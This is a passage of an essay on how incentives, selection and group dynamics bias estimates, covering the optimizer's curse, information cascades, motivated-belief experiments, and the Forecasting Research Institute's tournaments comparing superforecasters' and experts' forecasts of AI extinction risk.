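Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, reports large errors of this kind in transport planning. On average, urban rail projects cost 45 per cent more than forecast, after inflation, and carried half as many passengers as forecast. A project with both errors costs 2.9 times as much per passenger as its backers promised. The errors in his data became neither smaller nor less frequent over 70 years.

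Flyvbjerg was replying to an article by Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which blamed such forecasts largely on sincere optimism. He argued that they had underrated deliberate "cooking", in which planners produce the numbers that will get a project approved. He reasoned that optimists should learn from experience, and found it hard to believe that whole professions of forecasters had failed to do so for decades. He and his colleagues compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations with their data and thought the political one fitted best, which interviews with forecasters supported. They also found that executives were under heavy political pressure to produce rosy forecasts and suffered little for making them.

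This is good evidence that incentives affected the forecasts, but the lack of learning doesn't prove that anyone lied. The medical-device consultant favoured his client's product in nearly every choice without noticing, and nobody had pressured him. A planner whose career depends on new railways could do the same for decades, particularly if he faces no consequences when the trains run half empty. Even with honest planners, the optimizer's curse would add to the errors if cities approve the projects that look best.

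Lovallo and Kahneman recommended the "outside view", which means basing a forecast on how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg points out that sincere optimists would welcome this help, but people who deliberately falsify their forecasts have little reason to use it. A planner who deceives himself might agree to the method and then find reasons why his own railway is different.

An invented number can quickly influence an audience. In 2017, an outfit calling itself Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock four points ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a US senator. On PredictIt, a political betting market, the price of a contract paying one dollar if she won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Sempere and Lawsen recount the case as a warning for forecasting platforms, because anyone who knew the poll was coming could have bet on the fall.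 A political scientist who looked into it thought the main aim was probably to make fools of the press. Delphi Analytica denied that it had meant to move the market.

### Probabilities of AI catastrophe as badges

People who discuss the dangers of AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Some critics think that people use these numbers to show which group they belong to, giving a high number to side with the worried or a low one to side with the sceptics, and that they might give different numbers in private.

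Concern for reputation may lead people to state probabilities close to those their audience expects. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody could ever check the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always repeat what everyone already expected. Nobody can check a p(doom) today, and nobody would be left to check it after human extinction. Someone who wants to seem well informed is therefore safest giving a number near the one their listeners already respect. If the worried and the sceptics respect different numbers, public estimates will form two clusters.

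But estimates would also cluster by group if everyone were sincere. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to join a group that is trying to prevent it, and someone who thinks the idea is silly has a good reason to stay away. Members of each group then read the same arguments and talk to each other. So clustering alone doesn't show that people state their probabilities out of loyalty. This is the same observational equivalence problem that arises when desire is the suspected motive.

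It is also hard to guess which way a motive would push the number. An advocate who privately believes 40 per cent might say 60 to frighten a complacent audience, or 10 to avoid sounding like a crank to a government minister. Among friends who all say 40, he might say 90 to stand out. Someone who knew only that activists give high numbers in public could not tell whether those numbers were above, below or equal to what the activists privately believed.

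The question is vague enough that people can adjust their answers by interpreting it differently. One person may mean extinction by 2100, another any permanent loss of human control, and a third the risk if nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it. Two people who both say 20 per cent can therefore disagree widely about the risk. This vagueness makes credences hard to compare, but people can still use a number to signal which group they belong to, since listeners only need to know whether it is high or low.

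A probability that signals membership in a group can still be honest. Someone may believe 20 per cent after years of thought and also enjoy belonging to a group that shares that estimate. A listener can learn about his belief from the number only if he would have said something else had he believed something else. Suppose everyone in some circle whose private credence is between 1 and 30 per cent says "about ten" because that sounds concerned but sane. A newcomer who hears "about ten" then learns nothing about where in that range the speaker's credence lies. She would learn more from his reasons, or from what evidence would change his mind.

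The studies of contests, analysts, partisans and railways show that people sometimes fit a number to its audience, so it is credible that some people state a p(doom) partly to signal membership in a group. But none of the studies measured p(doom), so they can't show how much of anyone's number comes from this. Testimony can't settle it either, because a person who says that his friends inflate their numbers is guessing at their private beliefs, and one who says that he doesn't inflate his own may be doing so without realizing it, as Kunda described.

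An experiment could better test whether an audience affects the probabilities people state. Marinovic and colleagues discuss detecting strategic forecasts by comparing anonymous surveys of professional forecasters with surveys that print their names. Researchers could do the same with p(doom), after defining doom and setting a time frame. They could randomly assign people to answer anonymously or under their own names, or tell some that worried colleagues will read the answers and others that sceptics will. If the numbers differed between the groups, the audience would be the likely cause.

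Paying for correct answers would be no use here, but an appeal for accuracy like the one in Prior's survey is free and doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. A null result would be harder to interpret. Partisans in Prior's survey favoured their own side even when only researchers saw their answers, so a person who has stated a probability for years to show which group he belongs to might give the same one in private, and by then he might believe it.

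## How groups select and repeat estimates

A group's view can be biased even if every member estimates carefully and reports the result honestly. Someone has to decide which projects deserve attention, and only some members publish their estimates. Most members have also heard a few of the others' estimates before settling on their own.

### Picking the best of ten charities

Suppose a donor estimates how much good each of ten charities does with a thousand dollars. Each charity in fact does 10 units of good, and her estimates have a standard error of 5 and are as likely to be too low as too high. If she gives to the charity with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 17.7 on average, but her donation will do only 10 units of good, even though she did not favour any charity in her calculations.

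This is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) described in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The highest of several rough estimates is usually highest partly because its error was upward, and that error tends to be larger when there are more options. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). With thirty options, the average overestimate is about two standard errors, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post. A donor who compared thirty such charities would expect about 20 from the one with the highest estimate, twice what she would get.

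This holds even if the charities aren't equal. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the charity that is truly best, and that estimate is right on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least the true value of the best charity, and no charity she picks can be worth more than that.

A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate overestimates its value most when the charities are equally good. If one is far better than the others, she will usually pick it on merit. With three charities whose true values lie one standard error apart, she picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 standard errors on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected after a consultant noticed it (Smith and Winkler 2007). The overestimate shrinks more slowly than they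 first reported as the gaps between the charities' true values grow.

Errors that affect all the options equally don't cause the curse, because they don't change which option ranks first. For example, if the donor is too optimistic about the exchange rate, every charity in the same country looks better by the same proportion.

### Shrinking the winner

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what the donor would have expected before she made it. Rough estimates should move further than precise ones. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the formula is:

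corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × T² ÷ (T² + S²)

Here m is the average true value of charities of this kind, T is the standard deviation of their true values, and S is the standard error of the estimate. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. Smith and Winkler showed that if the donor applies it with the right values, her choice will no longer disappoint her on average.

It is difficult to choose the right values for the formula. If the donor assumes that the charities' true values have a standard deviation of 5, the formula moves 17.7 halfway back to 10, giving about 13.8. But the ten charities in the example are equally good, so the actual standard deviation is zero and the estimate should go all the way back to 10. Ben-Haim also asks where the donor is supposed to get these probability distributions.

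She can roughly estimate T from her own estimates, because their variance should be about T² + S². In the example their variance is about 25 and S² is also 25, which leaves no variance to attribute to real differences between charities. If she thinks her standard error is only 3, she will attribute 16 of the 25 to real differences and reduce 17.7 only to 14.9. People who are overconfident about their estimates will therefore correct them too little. Someone who wants the top charity to look good can also choose a high m or T, which fewer readers will examine than the estimate itself.

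If all the estimates are equally rough and the donor uses the same m and T for each, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so she gives to the same charity but expects less from it. The order can change when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose she compares ten well-studied charities, each worth 10 and estimated with a standard error of 1, with ten speculative ones, each worth 8 and estimated with a standard error of 5. The highest estimate will be about 11.5 among the well-studied charities and about 15.7 among the speculative ones, so she will usually choose a speculative charity, which is worth less. With the correct values of m and T, which are 9 and 1, those estimates shrink to 10.3 and 9.3, and she chooses a well-studied charity instead.

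A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay shared on the EA Forum, worried that effective altruists make this mistake when they compare causes. They are much less certain about the value of AI safety research, for example, than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people. A high estimate for the research therefore needs a larger correction than a high estimate for cash transfers, though this doesn't show that the research is overrated.

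titotal explained the curse to charity donors in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). One reader of the post preferred to weigh several kinds of evidence instead of correcting one calculation, and quoted GiveWell, which calls cost-effectiveness its most important input but does not judge programmes on that alone. More evidence should make the errors smaller, but it doesn't remove the curse, because a donor who picks the charity that makes the best overall impression will probably overrate it.

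### Who publishes an estimate

People choose causes much as donors choose charities. Suppose 1,000 people each honestly estimate the value of working on some problem. The true value is 10 and the standard error is again 5. Only the 100 people with the highest estimates go to work on the problem. Their average estimate is about 18.8.

The hundred who chose to work on the problem then write most of the reports, because that is now their job. The 900 who decided against it have little reason to publish anything about it. A newcomer who reads ten reports by ten different people will find that they roughly agree, since nine in ten of the hundred have estimates between about 16 and 22. This agreement arises because everyone with a low estimate left before writing a report, but she may think that independent researchers have converged on the answer.

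If the hundred keep collecting evidence as they work and take it seriously, their estimates should fall towards 10. But people who become discouraged are also more likely to leave, and they may not explain why in public. New enthusiasts replace them.

Ignoring the hundred who joined would be a mistake. They know far more about the problem than people who considered it for an afternoon, and some may have joined because they knew something the others didn't. Critics are a selected group too. Someone who looks into a cause and finds it about as good as its supporters say has no obvious reason to write about it. A reader may therefore see enthusiastic reports and a few harsh critiques, with little from the people in between. To correct for this, she would need to hear from everyone who had looked into the cause, including those who lost interest.

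The audience can also influence what people pass on. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) found that people became less truthful when he rewarded them for seeming truthful to the receiver. They sent more false messages that suited the receiver's beliefs.

### Why a hundred people can count for less than two

Averaging a group's estimates reduces random error only if its members make different errors. If every estimate has the same variance and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n estimates is the variance of a single estimate multiplied by r + (1 − r)/n. Adding people shrinks the second term, which comes from each member's separate errors, but not the first, which comes from errors they share.

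With a hundred people and a correlation of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.604. For two independent people it is 0.5, so the group of a hundred is less accurate than two independent people. The table shows how many independent people would be as accurate as a group of ten or a hundred.

| Correlation | Ten people are worth | A hundred people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
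| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Correlation also makes a group's average look more accurate than it is. If each of the hundred estimates has a standard error of 5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the estimates will differ from each other with a standard deviation of only about 3.2. Someone who treats them as independent will divide this by ten, the square root of a hundred, and conclude that the average has a standard error of about 0.3. Its real standard error is about 3.9, roughly twelve times as large.

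Members may share errors because they read the same survey, learned the subject from the same blog, or defer to the same person. Suppose a hundred people each have an independent estimate with a standard error of 5, and each averages it with the published figure of a well-known researcher who is no more accurate than they are. If the researcher's estimate is also independent, each person's standard error falls to about 3.5. But all of their estimates now contain half of the researcher's error, so the average of the hundred has a standard error of about 2.5, the same as the average of four independent estimates. If they had ignored the researcher, it would have been 0.5.

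Deferring can therefore be sensible for each member and still make the group's average much worse. The group can avoid this by collecting estimates before members hear each other's.

In a cascade, people defer so much that their own research no longer affects what they do. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a charity. Each has done research that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not what they found. If the first two endorse the charity, the third should too, even if her research was discouraging, because two good findings outweigh one bad one. The fourth learns nothing from her decision, because she would have endorsed the charity whatever she had found, so he and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

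If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two start over. The group settles on the wrong answer about 16 per cent of the time, however large it is. If a hundred people had voted according to their own research, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000. Nobody in the cascade is dishonest or reasoning badly. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, describes the people in such models as "cool-headed, rational information processors".

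Communities that state probabilities have an advantage here. Starting from even odds, the first person to find good news should say 70 per cent and the second 84. The third should say 93 per cent if her own research is encouraging and 70 if it is discouraging, a difference that an endorsement would have hidden.

This only helps if listeners know which earlier estimates each person has already taken into account. Suppose all three had encouraging results and said 70, 84 and 93 per cent. The right answer is 93, because the last person had already taken the first two estimates into account. A newcomer who treats them as three separate findings and multiplies the odds will get 99.4 per cent.

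### Discussion among people who want the same answer

Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, studied people who care what the answer is, unlike the people in a cascade. In their main experiment, 100 people at a Californian university took a short IQ test in sessions of 20. They then had three minutes to set a slider to the probability that they had scored in the top half of their session, and they could move it at any time. A proper scoring rule determined their chance of winning $10. After 45 seconds, each person could also see the slider of a partner they knew was in the same half.

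At first, people in the bottom half gave themselves an average 59 per cent chance of being in the top half, while those in the top half gave themselves 74 per cent. A partner's estimate therefore carried some information, and people should have taken low estimates into account as well as high ones. But the less confident partner moved an average of 53 per cent of the way towards the more confident partner's estimate, while the more confident partner moved only 9 per cent of the way towards the less confident one's, which could be due to chance. People in the bottom half who were less confident than their partners raised their estimates by 17 percentage points, which made those estimates less accurate.

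Sixty other people took the same test but never saw a partner's slider. Few of them changed their estimates during this period, and the changes had no consistent direction. Another 60 exchanged beliefs about a group the experimenters had randomly assigned them to, so they had no reason to prefer an answer. They responded to each other roughly as they should have.

Oprea and Yuksel compared the test-takers with an ideal reasoner who knew how informative a partner's confidence was. The test-takers gave high numbers nearly three times the weight that the ideal reasoner would, and they gave low numbers almost no weight. Ordinary confirmation bias doesn't explain this well, because it would have led people who thought they were in the bottom half to pay more attention to partners who agreed. This is good evidence that people were responding to what they wanted to believe.

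Halfway through, both partners saw the same test result, which they knew was right 75 per cent of the time. They responded about equally to good and bad results, which removed most of the extra optimism. Those who had started out less confident still ended up about 10 points higher than similar people who had never seen a partner's slider. Oprea and Yuksel argue that people knew how reliable the test result was but not how reliable their partner was, so they could decide that a flattering partner was well informed and a discouraging one was not. A forecaster's public record might make this harder, though the experiment did not test that.

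Conversation can also have the opposite effect. In *Are Biases Contagious?*, Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had pairs of people divide money in two games. In the first, one person chose whether to split a sum fairly or keep most of it. In the second, the other person divided another sum without knowing what the first had chosen. Someone who is thinking of keeping most of the money has a reason to believe the other person already did so. The experimenters randomly chose some of the second group to have only the fair option, so these people had no such reason.

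Among people who did not talk to anyone, 62 per cent of those who could be selfish themselves thought their partner had been selfish, compared with 42 per cent of those who could not. Among people who first chatted online with someone in the same position, the figures were 44 and 37 per cent, so the chat reduced the gap from 20 percentage points to 7.

The benefit disappeared when participants first saw two ready-made opinions, one on each side. The gap was then 10 points without a chat and 16 with one. That increase could be due to chance, but the effect of chatting was significantly worse than when there were no ready-made opinions. The chats were about equally long in both conditions and covered the same topics. Grunewald and colleagues suggest that the opinions gave people a justification for what they wanted to think, so a partner who disagreed influenced them less.

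It is hard to say which experiment is more like a discussion on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Oprea and Yuksel's participants exchanged only numbers, while Grunewald's also gave reasons, as people on forums do. But forum discussions usually already include arguments for each side, which makes them more like the condition in which talking did not help.

### Bad news that everyone has seen

Bénabou's model shows how a group might ignore bad news even if nobody hides it. Members work on a joint project, and each member's outcome depends on both her own effort and everyone else's. They all receive the same news about whether the project is worthwhile. Because they enjoy looking forward to success, they are tempted to ignore bad news, at the risk of wasting more effort.

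How tempted a member is to ignore bad news depends on how the other members' denial affects her. Suppose the project is only somewhat less profitable than she hoped, and their work still benefits her. Their optimism improves her prospects, so she finds the news easier to face. Now suppose she works at a bank whose loans are going bad, and her colleagues respond by making more of them. If she faces the news, she must also accept that they are making things worse, so she has more reason to ignore it. If she then makes more bad loans herself, she gives her colleagues more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

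Let H be the value of a member's effort if the project is good, and L its value if the project is bad, which is negative at the bank. Let q be the probability of good news and d the share of each member's outcome that depends on the others. If (1 − q)(H − L) is less than d × (−L), the same group could settle on either realism or denial when its members' taste for hopeful thoughts is within a certain range. In that range, members face bad news if the others do and deny it if the others do. If H is 1, L is −1 and q is 0.8, the condition requires d to be more than 0.4. Leaders matter most, because their choices affect subordinates more than subordinates' choices affect them, and subordinates tend to copy their realism or denial.

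L measures the value of the effort relative to the alternative, so a charity that does a little good still counts as harmful if its money would have done more good elsewhere. Effective altruists care about that comparison, which could make them especially prone to shared denial. But the model predicts denial mainly in groups that are hard to leave. A donor can easily switch charities, while a researcher who has spent ten years on one cause has much more to lose by switching.

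The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that there was no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He cited a study of the American housing bubble which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of other industries. This suggests that the managers believed what they were telling customers. But they may have trusted the market because of what they had seen in their work, without denying anything.

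The model also gives organisations a reason to protect dissenters before bad news arrives. Once it does, everyone may prefer to silence the person who keeps mentioning it, even those who would earlier have agreed to protect her.

### When stubborn people make a good group

The psychologists Mercier and Sperber argued in 2017 that confirmation bias can help a group and may have evolved for this purpose. When people disagree, each looks for the best arguments for their own side, and the group can then compare them. A person with the same bias who reasons alone considers the case for only one side.

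The formula for the variance of an average shows how stubbornness could make a group's average more accurate even while making each member's estimate less accurate. Suppose stubbornness doubles the variance of each person's estimate but reduces the correlation between estimates from 0.6 to 0.1. With a hundred people, the variance of the average falls from 0.604 to 0.218 times that of one original estimate.

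Mercier and Sperber's argument depends on people judging arguments more fairly than they produce them. Ballarini and Sloman's small experiment gives it some support, because numerate people seemed to do this. Schwardmann's study of debaters is evidence against it, since arguing with the other side for an hour did not remove their bias.

In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) simulated groups that choose between two slot machines. One machine pays out 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. Each member starts with a random impression of both. In every round, each member plays 1,000 times on the machine they think is better, then shares the results with everyone.

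Members always learn from their own results, but biased members sometimes ignore other people's. The program takes the probability a member would have given those results and raises it to the power t to get the chance that she accepts them. If t is 0, she accepts everything. If she would have given the results a 10 per cent chance, she accepts them 56 per cent of the time when t is 0.25 and 32 per cent of the time when t is 0.5.

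Groups with more bias settled on the better machine more often. In an unbiased group, a run of bad luck with that machine can lead everybody to abandon it, and then nobody plays it again and discovers that it was better. In a biased group, members who like the better machine are slower to give it up, and their results eventually convince the others. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, but a few of the biased groups with t at 0.75 were still divided after 30,000, so a group that needs a decent answer soon may do better without the bias.

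More severe bias can stop a group from learning. When Gabriel and O'Connor changed the program so that members rejected every result they found too unlikely, some groups stayed permanently divided. Members who preferred the worse machine ignored the results that would have changed their minds.

The simulated groups also start with members who disagree about which machine is better. A community that people join because they already agree may have nobody who favours the alternative, like the hundred people who all thought a cause was worth about 19. Their stubbornness would then preserve a shared error. The simulated members also have no preferred winner, whereas Oprea and Yuksel's participants all hoped for the same answer and pushed each other towards it.

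Perhaps the most important difference is feedback. Biased members eventually learn which slot machine is better because they get thousands of clear results. People who disagree about whether cryonics will work get nothing comparable, so their stubbornness may preserve the disagreement without producing the evidence to settle it.

Other models are less encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022), people interpret a series of ambiguous public signals and discuss their opinions with friends. Only two kinds of opinion can form, and both are biased. The signals don't depend on what people believe, so stubborn members can't produce extra evidence by continuing to test an unpopular option. *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (Gallo and Langtry, 2020) found that confirmation bias slows learning and increases polarisation when people give enough weight to their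 own opinions.

Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether their result applies to real groups. They note that groups can keep investigating several options in other ways, such as communicating less or searching in different places. Members can then continue testing an unpopular option without ignoring evidence against it.

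## What months of debate did to forecasts of AI risk

People who disagree about whether AI will wipe out humanity can't settle the question by comparing payouts, as the simulated gamblers did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether argument and prize money could bring their views closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts typically worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or similar threats at universities, research labs and think tanks.

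Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers later brought superforecasters and experts together, and teams wrote up their arguments for others to read. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

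The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For questions about later dates, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers. They also gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants with strong arguments had a reason to share them, unlike the forecasters on Metaculus who kept theirs to themselves.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts in this table are the roughly 30 who specialised in AI.

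| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2.13 and 12 per cent. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and that few people, even among the most active, changed their minds.

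People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear war. They may think the world is more fragile, or they may be less comfortable writing down very small percentages. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

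### Looking for support when nobody will keep score

Suppose an expert who puts the risk from AI at 3 per cent meets a superforecaster who puts it at 0.4 per cent. If each thinks the other is about as likely to be right as they are, both should move well towards the middle. After four months of discussion, however, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had moved much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as probability theory recommends. They suggest it is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely as "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded".

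Someone who predicts that AI will pass a difficult maths test by 2024 may look foolish in two years, so she has a reason to look for signs that she is wrong. She doesn't have that reason when she makes a prediction about 2100, because nobody will be around to hold her to it.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much long-range risk from AI other people would predict, as you would expect if they had mostly read and remembered arguments on their own side.

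The first finding could also be explained by when people expect AI to become dangerous. Someone may think AI will be harmless until it is much more capable than people, and then extremely dangerous. If she expects this to happen around 2045, her forecasts for 2030 should look ordinary and her forecasts for 2100 should look extreme, even if she has weighed every argument fairly. According to a passage quoted under the institute's announcement, the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. Both explanations predict this agreement. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep a question's date fixed and vary only whether people expect to be scored on it.

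The measure of extremeness also matters. The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, but the ratio between them shrinks from 200 to 8.

The second finding is a little harder to explain away, because these people had spent months reading other participants' views. A person who knows only her own estimate can reasonably guess that others will be somewhere near it. Still, the participants may have been generalising from the people they knew. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes one participant, Peter McCluskey, who wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent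 AI progress was hype. The opinions he encountered there were one-sided, though he may not have chosen them in order to be agreed with.

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts overall, but Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting each other. They form a fairly small social circle and have often discussed forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

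Participants could also have stuck to their forecasts because they trusted their own group more. The experts knew more about the subject, and the superforecasters had better records on short-range questions about world politics and economics, but nobody had a record of forecasting extinction. If each group sincerely thought its own qualification mattered more, neither had to change its forecast after hearing the other's. Confirmation bias could have affected that judgement too, but the result can be explained without it.

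Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 per cent. Only about 20 experts answered, so these ratios are rough, but a good part of the dispute seems to be about what happens after such AI exists.

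Perhaps the debate wasn't very good. Fifty-one per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of superforecasters. In the comments under the announcement, participants complained that feedback often took more than a week to arrive and that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had forgotten his own reasoning by the time feedback arrived. Another said he had never changed his mind about anything in a comment thread and wanted video calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

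The sceptics may also not have known the arguments well enough. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. If they were less worried because they didn't know the arguments, a proper explanation should worry them more. But worry could easily be the cause instead, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

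### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers (out of 172, counting each date separately). In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a post on the results, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups and found almost no difference. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither did better, person by person, than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. (Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.)

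Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
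| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four happened largely because AI improved faster than nearly anyone in the tournament expected, so it is safer to count them as something closer to one surprise. If they were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour.

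These forecasts are now dated, because participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters expected AI's first olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it came within three years. The superforecasters had given that a one-in-forty chance, which is a reason for caution in quoting their 0.38 per cent. AI has since gone well beyond school competitions and now speeds up AI research itself. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect it to outdo the best human researchers in that field during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

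That doesn't make the 3 per cent estimate right. An AI winning a gold medal doesn't show that it would harm anyone, and the institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and the long-range risk they predicted. This is a weak test, because the questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and most had nothing to do with what divides people about AI. Still, it means neither side can use its overall score to claim authority about 2100.

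One possible reason the superforecasters underestimated AI is that they were looking for evidence that it was hype. Many had seen decades of failed promises about AI, and someone who expects another disappointment will find plenty of signs of one. That would be ordinary confirmation bias rather than the mechanism Karger and colleagues propose, because feedback on the accuracy of these forecasts was coming soon, and the prospect of embarrassment should have kept the forecasters honest if it has that effect.

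A simpler explanation is that superforecasters assume by default that things change slowly. This assumption worked well across the 38 questions, as the success of the no-change formula shows, but it failed on AI. It also doesn't explain why they expected too much change in climate technology. They thought that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts were further off, at $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the superforecasters by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60.

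The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about the other field. Experts may tend to expect their own subjects to move quickly, and AI happened to move even faster than they expected. If the AI experts had been exaggerating progress to support their fears, they should have overestimated it. Instead they underestimated it, giving the actual results an average probability of only 25 per cent. This is decent evidence against the common suspicion that worried experts exaggerate AI progress, but not evidence about whether they exaggerate the danger once powerful AI exists.

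### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree look for what would settle their dispute, meant to fix the tournament's weaknesses. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put it above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this second group, and the rest were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject.

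The sceptics and the worried participants argued for eight weeks on a forum and in one-to-one video calls. A moderator joined about 35 of the calls and asked each person to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and questioned outside specialists on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

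The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the worried.

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth raised one only to correct a typing error), and the sceptics' average fell slightly. The organisers had also picked people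 for holding extreme views, and such people's views tend to become a little less extreme whatever happens to them.

The worried participants did at least respond to good news. Someone determined to keep a high estimate of the risk could have dismissed the politicians' interest as empty talk.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 per cent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment on the point in dispute, whereas most of the 22 forecasters' questions will not resolve until 2030.

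Rosenberg and colleagues think the project is moderate evidence against poor engagement as the explanation for the continued disagreement. At the end of the project, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. Karger said in an interview that he knew of no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

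But the researchers judged the match themselves. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's case left out the first claim on that group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

The sceptics repeatedly said that extinction would take a long chain of unlikely events. One worried participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described this as "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with "default-failure" reasoning, which multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go right. Each side had its own list of required stages, so the multiple-stage fallacy could mislead either side.

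### What would change their minds

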